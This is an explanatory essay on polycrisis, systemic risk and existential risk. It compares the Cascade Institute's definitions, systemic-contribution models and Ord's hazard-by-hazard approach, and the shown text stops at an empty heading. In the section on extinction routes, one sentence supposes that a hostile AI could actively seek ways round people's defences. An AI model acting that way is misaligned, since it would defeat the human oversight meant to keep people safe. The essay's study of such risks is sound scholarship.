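# Polycrisis and existential risk, and whether generalists can match specialists

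## What existential risk, systemic risk and polycrisis mean

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct or suffer a comparably bad and permanent loss of its prospects. Researchers in the field study threats such as nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. They disagree about whether a researcher should study one of these threats thoroughly or all of them together.

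Some researchers argue that the threats affect one another so much that nobody can understand one alone, and many of them call the combination a "polycrisis". Others hold that progress comes from people who spend years on a single threat. A third group treats the threats as a portfolio and asks where more money or work would achieve the most. The dispute is harder to follow because writers use its main terms in different senses.

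### Extinction, collapse and global catastrophe

Extinction means no humans are left. Existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. Collapse means the breakdown of the states, trade and technical systems that most people depend on. A collapse, however terrible, is not existential if the survivors' descendants rebuild within a few centuries.

Global catastrophic risk has a lower threshold than existential risk. It is the risk of a worldwide disaster, which many researchers define as one that kills at least 10% of humanity, though some set the figure as high as 25%. Ten per cent of today's population is more than 800 million people, and losing them would return the world to roughly its 2016 population. *What Is a Global Polycrisis* (Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022), a paper from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, reports that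 other scholars define the threshold as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. That is a much stricter test than a 10% death toll, because a world that had lost a tenth of its people might still have working governments and harvests. Researchers who give different probabilities for "global catastrophe" may therefore be estimating different things.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

For a house beside a river, a flood is the hazard, the event or process that does the damage. The exposure is whatever is in the water's path, such as the house, the furniture and the family. The vulnerability is any weakness that makes the same flood do more harm, such as a fuse box in the cellar. The owner can lower the risk by supporting a dam upstream, moving away, or putting the fuse box on the first floor.

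On a global scale, a huge volcanic eruption is a hazard, everyone who depends on crops grown under the darkened sky is exposed, and low grain reserves are a vulnerability. The same low reserves would make a nuclear war or a new crop disease deadlier, so two hazards can share a vulnerability even though neither causes the other.

In *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, Liu and Renn (2025) describe the fixed order of steps in ordinary risk assessment. The analyst identifies a hazard, works out who or what is exposed, and estimates how much harm a given exposure does to a target with a given vulnerability. The analyst then produces a probability function for the resulting damage. Liu and Renn object that analysts usually do this for one hazard at a time, as if society could deal with risks one after another.

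### Where the word polycrisis comes from

The French complexity theorist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used *polycrise* as a subheading in their 1993 book *Terre-Patrie*. They wrote that humanity has "no single vital problem, but many vital problems", and that the tangle of these is itself the number one problem (translation quoted in Patel, 2026, *Polycrisis*). Many scholars writing in English date the word to 1999, the year of the English edition. The translator of that edition turned the noun into an adjective, "polycrisical". Mesnil-Duprat (2026) argues in *From Crisology to Polycrisis* that this change helped to keep the idea obscure among English readers.

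Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, brought the word "polycrisis" into politics in 2016. The *Speech by Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Assembly of SEV*, given to the Greek federation of enterprises on 21 June, applied it to Europe's security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum due two days later. These had arrived together, he said, and "They also feed each other". In 2018 he told an audience that the European Union had turned the page on its polycrisis, which he treated as regional and temporary.

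The economic historian Adam Tooze brought the word "polycrisis" to a far larger audience. In a newspaper column, *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, Tooze (2022) wrote that the shocks "interact so that the whole is even more overwhelming than the sum". In the 1970s, he argued, a worried person could blame everything on a single cause, such as late capitalism or too much growth, and imagine a single sweeping remedy. Tooze thought this was no longer plausible. Patel disagrees, and sees today's crises as the result of a long exhaustion of capitalism that is economic, social and ecological at once. Anyone who accepts Patel's diagnosis has a reason to work on that common root before any particular threat.

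The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that the word "polycrisis" came up throughout the panel discussions at Davos in January 2023. Mesnil-Duprat counts fewer than 100 mentions a year in Google Scholar before 2020 and more than 7,600 in 2025. Tooze has since had reservations about the term. Patel reports that in September 2025 Tooze pointed to calm financial markets and to how much of the current disruption is intentional, comparing it to a stabbing, which is a murder rather than a crisis. Patel replies that a murder also has means, motive and opportunity, and that present conditions supply them. In *Polycrisis revisited*, Tooze still calls the term relevant in particular contexts. The point about intent matters for existential risk because someone could deliberately start a nuclear war or release an engineered pathogen.

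### How the definition changed

The Cascade Institute tried to make "polycrisis" a research term. Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022) observed in *A Call for An International Research Program*, written in December 2021, that scientists know a great deal about individual global risks but little about the causal links among them. The institute published a formal definition in April 2022 and replaced it that September in the second version of *What is a global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022). Its much-cited 2024 definition, "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems", keeps the September wording almost unchanged, so the main change came between April and September 2022.

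| | April 2022 | September 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What combines | Systemic risks, which may or may not come to pass | Crises, which are already doing harm |
| How many | Three or more risks | Crises in "multiple" global systems |
| How they combine | They interact and could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems | They become causally entangled |
| Harm needed for a *global* polycrisis | The potential to degrade humanity's prospects irreversibly and catastrophically | A significant degrading of humanity's prospects |

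Janzwood and Homer-Dixon chose the number three because researchers can analyse two interacting risks, such as a pandemic and climate change, without a new concept, but the possible combinations multiply as more risks are added. Two risks form one combination, three form four (three pairs and the full set), and ten form 1,013, including 45 pairs. Most of these combinations may be harmless, and researchers cannot tell which ones matter from the count alone.

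The lower threshold of harm changed the meaning more than the loss of the number did. Under the April definition, a global polycrisis was a threat on the scale of the end of civilisation. Under the later one, the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the inflation and food shortages of the early 2020s are enough, and the institute's researchers think the world is in a polycrisis now. They deliberately left open how much harm counts as "significant". The statement that humanity is living through a polycrisis is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction. *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, a commentary on the institute's 2024 article, lists whether the world is in a polycrisis, at risk of one, or neither as a matter of current debate. Some of that debate is probably about the definition.

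Usage outside the institute is looser still. In *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,299 publications for the word and its synonyms and kept 59 for analysis. They read another 45 in full but rejected them, partly or wholly because the term was used only as a buzzword. In the 59 they found 22 definitions or descriptions. Sixteen of these mentioned multiple crises and 14 mentioned entanglement, but only 11 included effects that cascade or exceed the sum of the parts, the feature that made the word famous. Authors also disagreed about whether there is one polycrisis or several. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon had warned against using "the global polycrisis" as a name for all of humanity's troubles, arguing that such a label explains nothing.

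In *More than a buzzword*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) asked fifty experts to sort statements about polycrisis by how far they agreed with them. All fifty rejected the view that the term is just a buzzword and agreed that a polycrisis spreads across sectors and borders. But their answers fell into four framings, which differed over what drives a polycrisis and how far to trust existing systems of knowledge.

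### Polycrisis without extinction, and extinction without polycrisis

A polycrisis need not be existential, as Europe's troubles in the 2010s show. The debt crisis, the arrival of refugees and the rise of the far right worsened one another but never threatened human survival. The global financial crisis of 2008–09 is a worldwide example. It combined with strains on oil and food supplies to cause bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest in many countries, but it passed. Most of the crises that polycrisis researchers list are of this kind. In the sample of Rakowski and colleagues, climate change appeared in 51 publications, human health in 41, inequality in 28, and conflicts and wars in 26.

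An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be the opposite case, an existential catastrophe with one cause and no contributing crises. A smaller asteroid is harder to classify because it could make many systems fail together. It might kill most of its victims by darkening the sky, and the failed harvests could then bring down trade and governments. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon classify by origin, so they count an asteroid strike as a global catastrophic risk and not as a polycrisis, because it begins in one system, however many it wrecks. That rule is clear, but it takes attention away from the later failures, which may decide whether the survivors recover.

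### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until it disables the whole system, or other systems too. Much of the early work on it concerned banks, where one default can set off others. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon give the example of a drought that ruins harvests in one region, causes food shortages in another and ends in riots. They count this as one systemic risk because it has one starting point. For it to become a polycrisis, other systemic risks would have to combine with it. They imagine rival great powers interfering in the hungry countries' elections, bringing authoritarian governments to power and worsening the food shortage.

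The two ideas have a good deal in common. Both concern complex causes, effects out of proportion to their triggers, harm that crosses borders, and deep uncertainty. Liu and Renn nevertheless find three differences:

- Research on systemic risk looks mainly at conditions before a disaster and at prevention, while research on polycrisis looks more at how to handle several crises once they have begun.
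- Researchers generally assume that a systemic risk arises within a single system. A polycrisis involves crises in several, and Liu and Renn include crises that coincide by chance, provided that their impacts interact.
- Writers on systemic risk stress the complexity of the risks, and writers on polycrisis the complexity of the systems around them.

The second difference is less sharp than it sounds, because it depends on where one system stops and the next begins. An analyst who treats food and energy as separate systems will count two crises where a colleague who puts both under "the economy" counts one. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon concede that researchers often settle such boundaries by negotiation. The first difference, timing, is easier to apply. A systemic risk might happen, while a polycrisis, in the later definition, is already under way. The stricter Cascade researchers would also reject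 the coincidences that Liu and Renn accept, until somebody shows a causal link.

### Generalists, specialists and three separate claims

In this dispute, a generalist is a person or organisation that assesses many different risks, with less depth in each. A specialist, such as a virologist or an institute that works only on nuclear weapons, has deep knowledge of one risk or one discipline. An institute that covers ten threats is a generalist even if everyone on its staff is a specialist.

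People who argue for studying the threats together often treat three claims as one: that the risks interact, that researchers should therefore assess them jointly, and that generalists can do this well. Liu and Renn move from the first claim to the second in one sentence, writing that interacting crises "must be comprehended and responded to collectively as a whole".

Whether the risks interact is a factual question, separate from the methodological question of whether to assess them jointly, and the answer may differ from pair to pair. Even if two risks interact, the interaction could be too weak to change any decision, or so poorly understood that a joint model would contain more guesswork than knowledge. Joint assessment could also be right for risks that don't interact. For example, a foundation with one budget has to compare asteroids with pandemics even if neither affects the other.

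The claim about generalists concerns their competence, and neither of the other claims settles it. Specialists from several fields could carry out a joint assessment without a generalist on the team. Generalists could also be good at judging individual risks but poor at judging how risks combine. Homer-Dixon and colleagues complain that knowledge of the links is shallow, which is a fair reason to study them but also a reason to doubt that anyone, generalist or specialist, is yet an expert on them.

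## The case for assessing catastrophic risks as one system

People can argue for studying the threats together without ever using the word "polycrisis". In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Almost every catastrophe reaches people through one global system of trade, food, energy, communications and government.
2. That system amplifies shocks, and it also generates most of the hazards.
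3. Anyone who adds up separately studied risks therefore misses part of the total.
4. The risks share drivers, and action on a shared driver lowers several risks at once.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, come closest to defending all four. Most of them work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They wanted to join two fields that had had little contact. Writers on systemic risk and polycrisis study how danger arises in a connected world, but mostly look at disasters well short of global catastrophe. Those who do study global catastrophe often look at one hazard at a time.

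The case for joint assessment depends on the third and fourth premises, because a critic could accept the first two and still think asteroid researchers and virologists should work separately.

### One system between the hazard and its victims

Lists of "existential risks" usually consist of hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Arnscheidt and colleagues think this leaves out how society responds when a hazard strikes. They prefer to speak of global catastrophic risk in the singular, with many contributors. They argue that nearly all of this risk passes through the same worldwide network of human relations and material flows. They allow a few exceptions, such as vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would kill everyone however well society was organised.

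Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, reached a similar view from law and disaster studies. They object to the field's attention to single events that would kill everyone quickly. Past civilisations mostly declined slowly and for several reasons at once, which is what the authors mean by "boring". They write the risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

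In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The third term, exposure, covers where and how widely hazards and vulnerabilities come into contact. Nobody has units for vulnerability or exposure, so the formula can guide thinking but can't be used to calculate risk. Because the terms are multiplied, a minor hazard can be deadly if a society is fragile, and a severe one may do little harm if the society is robust.

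Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Some exist because nobody has acted, as with the lack of an asteroid defence programme. Others are by-products of what people do, such as the vulnerability created by planting the same few staple crops everywhere. Governments keep still others on purpose. A state that stands ready to launch its missiles on a warning, knowing that warning systems can fail, accepts a chance of accidental nuclear war to deter its enemies. Law can do much more about launch procedures than about the human need for food.

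The first premise is close to true, but it proves very little. Hospitals have heart specialists even though every disease acts on a single body. The case for assessing the risks as one system depends on whether the global system changes the size of the harm so much that a hazard specialist would get the answer wrong.

### How a stress and a trigger make a crisis

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of how such a system fails, and contains the Cascade Institute's much-cited definition of polycrisis. It defines a crisis as a sudden event, or series of events, that does significant harm to a large number of people in a fairly short time. Because the harm has to actually happen, the Cuban missile crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis under this definition.

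They picture a system as a ball in a bowl. The ball keeps moving, but the sides of the bowl hold it within a familiar range, called the system's equilibrium, just as prices, laws and habits keep an economy within one. Stresses, such as rising inequality or a warming climate, build up over years or decades and make the bowl shallower. A trigger, which is a fast event lasting days or months, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising, then pushes the ball over the edge, although the same push in a deeper bowl would have let it roll back.

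The crisis begins when the ball leaves its bowl and ends when the system returns to its old equilibrium or settles into a new one. If the ball rolls back into a bowl that is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

The financial crisis of 2008–09 is their worked example. The stresses were a growing trade in opaque securities backed by overvalued housing, and banks that owned more and more of each other's debt. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, describes one link between the collapse and the wider crisis that few people had foreseen. The Reserve Primary Fund, the oldest money market fund in the United States, had invested some of its supposedly safe assets in Lehman. When the bankruptcy froze those assets, the fund had to price its shares below a dollar, and credit markets seized up. The crisis ended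 when central banks rescued the large commercial banks and cut interest rates. The world economy then settled into a new equilibrium of weak demand and low growth, which lasted until the pandemic.

Separating stress from trigger is useful in practice. Canada had its worst recorded wildfire season in 2023, and several politicians blamed it entirely on lightning and careless campers. The commentary *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* treats this as a fixation on triggers. Some spark will ignite a forest that is dry enough, so the dryness deserves more of the attention.

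The model fits existential risk imperfectly. Lawrence and colleagues point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering because they were stable, and so were not crises. By the same reasoning, a permanent worldwide tyranny would not be a crisis once established, though it might well count as an existential catastrophe. The model can describe how the tyranny arose, but the worst of the harm would come afterwards.

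### Three ways for crises to spread

Lawrence and colleagues then ask how trouble in one system reaches another. They adapt three pathways from a study of thirty abrupt changes in ecosystems, such as a forest turning into grassland.

The first is a common stress, such as an ageing population, which puts more demands on hospitals while shrinking the workforce that pays for them. Health care and public finance may then fail in the same decade without either causing the other to fail.

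Domino effects spread from one system to the next. Covid-19, for example, led governments to spend heavily, which helped set off inflation. A crisis can also worsen a slow-moving stress in another system, as the pandemic did with inequality.

In a feedback between systems, an effect acts back on its cause. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, they treat fewer patients properly, and the pandemic gets worse. Lawrence and colleagues also describe a slower loop. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders into power, they cut their countries off from world trade, and the turmoil increases. The leaders can then blame foreigners for the turmoil and gain more power.

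The paper also describes other links between crises, including a common trigger. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off both energy and food crises.

In *Synchronous Failure*, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a pattern behind recent global crises. As Arnscheidt and colleagues summarise it, the growing scale of human activity, denser connections and falling diversity favour three kinds of process. In a "long fuse big bang", pressure builds slowly until the system suddenly gives way. "Simultaneous stresses" are several pressures on a system at once. A "ramifying cascade" is a failure that branches outward through a network. Other researchers have applied these three processes to the collapse of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean. The later model keeps all of this but separates the slow causes from the fast ones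 and gives researchers a way to draw the links between systems.

Drawing links in a diagram does not show that they exist. Lawrence concedes in the commentary that science supports some of the arrows well, such as those for the causes of Covid-19, while others remain speculative, including the chain from extreme weather through mass migration to violence. The diagrams also show only feedbacks that make things worse. An analyst can find a stress and a trigger behind almost any disaster after it happens, so a harder test would be to name the overstressed system beforehand. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, acknowledge that no analysis of stresses has yet predicted precisely when and where a system would tip.

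### From crises to worst cases

Arnscheidt and colleagues build on this work with four terms: hazard, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk.

They argue that the global system itself produces the most worrying hazards. Asteroids come from outside it, but people made nuclear weapons, burn fossil fuels and are racing to build more powerful AI. This half of the second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't obviously favour the systemic view, because a small number of actors are responsible for much of the danger. They report that nine states hold all the nuclear weapons and that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Someone who wanted fewer warheads could start with those nine governments and wouldn't need a theory of complex systems. They reply that these actors' incentives make the dangerous choice look sensible, so replacing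 one of them would change little.

Amplification makes a catastrophe much larger than its direct damage. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in trade. The authors expect the great hazards to be amplified too. A nuclear war might kill more people by cooling the climate and ruining harvests than by blast, and extreme climate change might do the most harm through famine and conflict. They also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that AI could do catastrophic damage through accumulating social disruption.

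They think vulnerability is rising because the world is more connected, less diverse, and more dependent on technology that no single person understands. To show the effect of connection, they borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The example supports both sides of the argument, since trade relieves local famines every year but also makes a worldwide failure more likely. Nobody has measured how much more likely, because the world has not yet had a failure on that scale.

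Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but if a war stopped the flights, the suppressed warming would arrive quickly. A more general example is that survivors of a global collapse might find it hard to industrialise again, because earlier generations have burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, though survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities. If they were few and scattered, there might also be too few of them to cooperate and survive. A disaster that left the planet habitable could therefore still end in extinction, and an estimate based only on immediate deaths would miss that risk.

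For studying existential risk, the most useful part of the framework is probably its focus on what a catastrophe leaves behind, which can differ greatly even between catastrophes with the same death toll.

### Fragility without a villain

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that ordinary, useful inventions could bring about a collapse. The argument builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Manheim adds that even the harmless technologies may be dangerous in large numbers, because each new one depends on others and the whole system could eventually collapse.

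The simplest version is a short piece of probability. Suppose a system needs every one of its N components, and component *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The system works only if all of them work, so its chance of failure is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all ten of its components to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 9.6% chance of failing that year. With a hundred components, the chance is 63%. An old family farm needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and a distant server to calculate how much water its corn needs.

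By the same formula, if each of the hundred components had a backup that failed independently, the yearly chance of failure would drop from 63% to about 1%. Manheim's case therefore depends on why backups might be missing, or might fail along with the original. One reason is that a firm can lose no more than its own existence, however much its failure harms others, so it spends less on safety than society needs. Another is that similar components can share the same weaknesses. Processors that used the same technique for guessing their next instruction had closely related security flaws, known as Spectre. A third is that dependence is hard to see. Car makers learned after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 that their paint suppliers all bought the pigment for metallic colours from one factory, which the disaster had shut.

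Manheim therefore proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He acknowledges that this would be wrong if new technologies favoured robustness in every critical system, if society became rich enough to pay for ample reserves, or if engineers learned to find weak points before they fail. A collapse also requires that failures spread or strike together and that people cannot go back to simpler methods. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, since engineers designed them to survive the loss of components, and they mostly do.

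Manheim also argues that moderate spending on safety may increase the danger, because it makes failures rarer without ruling them out. Fewer failures mean fewer warnings, so engineers keep building on the weakness, and the eventual failure is larger. Manheim proposes funding research into technologies that add resilience. Surveillance and policing, which Bostrom considered as protection against black balls, would not help, because nobody in this scenario intends harm.

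Manheim's examples concern firms that recovered, so they are much better evidence that hidden dependence is common than that it will bring down a civilisation.

### A moderate eruption beside a chokepoint

Volcanoes are one of the better test cases for the systemic view. Researchers interested in extinction naturally look at the largest eruptions, which could darken the sky for years. Lara Mani and colleagues argued in 2021 that smaller ones deserve attention too, because so much critical infrastructure sits close to active volcanoes. Arnscheidt and colleagues write that this clustering greatly amplifies the risk even from lower-magnitude eruptions. Infrastructure clusters because new routes and cables tend to go where there are already many, so a few places become hubs without anyone planning it.

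A volcano might erupt beside a narrow strait that carries a large share of the world's container traffic, with data cables on the seabed and a cluster of chip factories on the shore. Even if the eruption were too small to affect the world's climate, ash could close the airports, ships could stay away, and an underwater landslide could cut the cables. Lawrence and colleagues would call the eruption the trigger and the slow concentration of traffic in one place the stress.

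After a few weeks, factories on other continents run out of parts. Some had used several suppliers as a precaution, but those suppliers all depended on the same plant. Manheim cites research in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back. Food prices rise in countries that import grain through the strait. Exporting governments then hold back grain to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further.

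A volcanologist who estimated only the deaths from ash and lava would have missed nearly all of this damage. But the chain would have to go much further to become a global catastrophe. Ships could take a longer route, and the world's crops would survive because the eruption would not darken the sky. The strait would have to close during another shortage, such as one caused by war or by poor harvests in several grain regions. The example is therefore strong evidence that moderate eruptions could do enormous economic damage, but weak evidence that they could kill a tenth of humanity on their own.

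It does make a good case for spare cables and alternative ports. They would be just as useful after a blockade or an accident.

### What a sum of separate estimates leaves out

Many governments and companies work from lists of risks, scored by likelihood and harm. The Cascade Institute's guide, *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, criticizes such lists for mixing triggers with stresses and treating the entries as independent. Lists based on surveys may also follow the news. Only four of the World Economic Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were in its top ten for 2024. The Forum also publishes maps of how its risks connect, but Lawrence and colleagues object that these show which risks people expect to appear together, not which risks cause others.

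Adding up separate risk estimates can miss the danger of disasters happening together. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of an eruption that spoils many harvests is 1%, and so is the chance that grain exporters ban sales abroad. One specialist finds that the world could survive the lost harvests if trade continued, and another finds that it could survive the bans if harvests were normal. Each reports no risk of global famine, so their estimates add up to zero. Suppose also that the eruption and the bans together would cause a famine. If the two were independent, that would happen about once in 10,000 years. But bad harvests make governments ban exports. If an eruption raised the chance of bans to 50%, the famine would happen about once in 200 years.

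So the third premise holds only for specialists who don't look beyond their subject. A volcanologist can read up on export bans and trace the effects of an eruption through to the end. Research on nuclear winter already does something similar, tracing the effects of burning cities on sunlight, crops and hunger while still studying a single hazard. Adding separate estimates also doesn't always understate the total risk. If a climate researcher and a nuclear researcher both count the same war over water, adding their estimates counts its victims twice.

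It is hard to decide where to stop when following the chain of effects, because each step rests on weaker evidence than the one before. Arnscheidt and colleagues write that nobody can know the full state of the global system and that abrupt surprises are to be expected. They call the result deep uncertainty, meaning that experts can agree neither on the possible outcomes nor on how likely each one is. They even doubt their own starting point, since describing risk as a hazard that strikes with some probability may be misleading when the causes are slow and set each other off.

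The most serious weakness in the case for joint assessment is that the complexity making separate estimates incomplete also makes a combined estimate unreliable. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest structured ways of pooling expert judgement. Another option is to write out plausible scenarios without attaching probabilities. These can expose a weak point such as the crowded strait, but a government can't use them to judge whether the strait matters more than the next pandemic.

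### Acting on shared drivers

The fourth premise requires less knowledge than the third, because a weakness that leaves people exposed to many hazards is worth fixing even if nobody can predict which will come first. Liu and colleagues' formula shows why. Suppose three disasters have yearly chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and each has a 50% chance of causing a global famine because food reserves are low. The total risk of famine is about 0.3% a year. Larger reserves that halved the chance of each disaster causing famine would reduce the total to 0.15%. Prevention alone would achieve the same reduction if it eliminated the most likely of the three disasters.

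These numbers are again invented, and the conclusion depends on the weakness being the same in all three cases, which it often isn't. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon names two conditions that make failures spread: dense connections and a lack of variety. For example, a blight spreads easily through a field of genetically identical corn and harms every plant equally. Yet he recommends different treatments for different crises. He would restrict travel to limit pandemics, since nobody can make people genetically more varied, but he would encourage variety in food, software and finance, since the world won't give up trade. This advice is sensible, but it comes from considering each hazard separately.

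A policy that eases one crisis may also aggravate another. A country that grows all its own food is less vulnerable to the closure of a shipping strait but more vulnerable to a bad harvest at home. Lawrence and colleagues see such trade-offs as a reason to assess risks together. This argument is persuasive even if the existing links between risks are weak, since a single careless policy can create a new one.

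Supporters of this approach also hope that, in a system that can tip suddenly, a small push in the right place might do a lot of good. Arnscheidt and colleagues call the search for such leverage points a major priority, but admit that no synthesis across the main risks exists yet. They also note that the warning signs of tipping points have often explained past changes better than they have predicted new ones.

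Governing the whole system is harder still because international institutions are weak, politicians focus on the short term, and nobody is clearly responsible for risks that cross every border. Arnscheidt and colleagues propose central risk offices that would monitor the contributors to catastrophe and plan a response. They also warn that top-down management copes badly with complexity, and that any body set up to govern the system becomes part of it and could make things worse. The proposal is consistent with this warning if the offices are modest and look for conflicts between policies rather than trying to steer the whole system.

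### Whether the word is worth keeping

A month before the Davos meeting of January 2023, Lawrence (2022) asked people to think more carefully about what the term meant, in *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword*. Later critics objected to the idea itself as well as to the term's popularity.

Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, accepts that a more connected world may be vulnerable to a more connected catastrophe, but he has two main complaints about the idea of polycrisis. The first is that much of the talk about it repeats the old fear of too many people and too few resources, associated with the economist Thomas Malthus, and that most of the rest is about climate change. The second is that people who use the term assume crises make each other worse. He asks how they can know this if the systems are as unpredictable as they say.

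Drezner gives two cases in which one crisis seems to have relieved another. China's long Covid lockdowns hurt its own economy, but weak Chinese demand helped hold down inflation elsewhere. When Russia cut off energy exports to Europe, a mild winter, probably connected with global warming, reduced the need for heating. He also mentions the economist Noah Smith, who argues that the world economy is full of mechanisms that push back against shocks. The 2021 shortages of ships and computer chips had turned into gluts by early 2023.

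Lawrence and colleagues reply that the Malthusian label misrepresents them because they don't explain everything by population and scarcity. They are mostly right. Homer-Dixon includes energy use and the total mass of humanity among his four signs that the world has changed, but he cites population mainly to explain how diseases spread. Drezner's other complaint is harder to answer. Lawrence and colleagues grant that one crisis may dampen another, but say the real danger is the loops that amplify crises. They identify which interactions researchers should worry about, but not how common these are.

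The historian Niall Ferguson was more dismissive. At Davos he called the polycrisis a "mirage" and said the world's troubles were "just history happening". Drezner offers some support for this view, noting that around 1920 the world had also just come through a great war in Europe and a deadly pandemic, and then faced soaring inflation and democracies turning inward.

Homer-Dixon answers that the underlying conditions have no precedent. Humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950, and the Earth takes in more heat than it gives off. There are eight billion people, up from two billion in 1925, and they are far more closely connected. Cholera took years to travel round the world in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, while a new virus now takes only weeks. His figure of 1.8 billion air passengers a year understates normal traffic because it comes from 2020, when the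 pandemic had grounded many flights. Arnscheidt and colleagues put the 2019 figure at 4 billion.

Ferguson and Homer-Dixon are partly arguing about different things. Nobody in the Cascade group claims that entangled crises are new, and Lawrence and colleagues cite the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09. *Understanding polycrisis* (2025) places historical events along a spectrum of polycrises, which seems better than arguing over whether the present one is unique. Researchers have also compiled a database of 150 past cases in which societies faced several crises, with outcomes ranging from collapse to successful reform. Ferguson is right that there is a long history to learn from, but his remark doesn't show that the next case will be as survivable as the earlier ones, most of which left large parts of the world untouched.

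The word "polycrisis" is unnecessary, since "connected", "uniform" and "short of reserves" describe the danger more exactly. The argument about hidden dependence holds up against the criticism, and so does the advice to repair weaknesses that many hazards share. But the claim that crises usually make each other worse can't just be assumed. It needs evidence from real crises, including those that eased each other.

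## The case for studying each risk separately and in depth

A researcher can accept that crises spread from one system to another and still think that the way to prevent human extinction is to study one threat at a time. Many things can cause hardship or collapse, but extinction requires something that reaches nearly everyone. People who favour depth argue that few hazards can do this and that identifying them takes technical knowledge. They also argue that each hazard mostly needs its own remedy, since a telescope that finds asteroids does not help against a virus.

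The clearest example of the approach is *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord works through the hazards in turn, asks how each could destroy humanity's prospects, and estimates the probability that it will do so in the next hundred years. He is a generalist, but his method depends on what specialists have found about each hazard.

### What it would take to kill everyone

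People adapt well and live on every continent and on remote islands. In the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these places and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Every attempt to understand and respond to it would also have to fail.

Most disasters fall far short of causing human extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how one could. Soil erosion and deforestation could badly weaken civilisation, but they have no plausible direct route to extinction. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction.

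The hazards that worry Ord more can grow from local events into global ones. A ten-kilometre asteroid is tiny compared with the Earth, but it could throw up enough dust to darken the whole sky. Very large eruptions and burning cities could do the same. The particles rise too high for rain to wash them out, and the cold that follows shortens the growing season everywhere. Living things can spread by copying themselves. A hostile group or AI could actively look for ways round people's defences. This is why Ord thinks engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than natural ones. A natural virus evolves to spread and kills its hosts only when that helps it spread, but someone who designs a virus may want to kill as many people as possible.

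The same atmospheric scientists can study the cooling after an asteroid impact, an eruption or a nuclear war, which slightly weakens the case for dividing research by hazard.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that searching for ways everyone could die distorts research. The less people know about a hazard, the harder it is to rule out a scenario in which it causes extinction, so speculative hazards such as AI get priority over well-studied ones such as climate change. They write that a field looking for a single cause of extinction "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction in the world as it is.

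Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, imagines a case that fits the polycrisis view. Climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation drive a group of terrorists to release several engineered pathogens, and humanity dies out largely because governments respond badly. Blaming only synthetic biology would be misleading. But nobody in the story could kill everyone without the pathogens, and even good governments might fail against worse ones. Anyone asking whether such an extinction was possible would have to start with the biology.

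### How Ord reached his estimates

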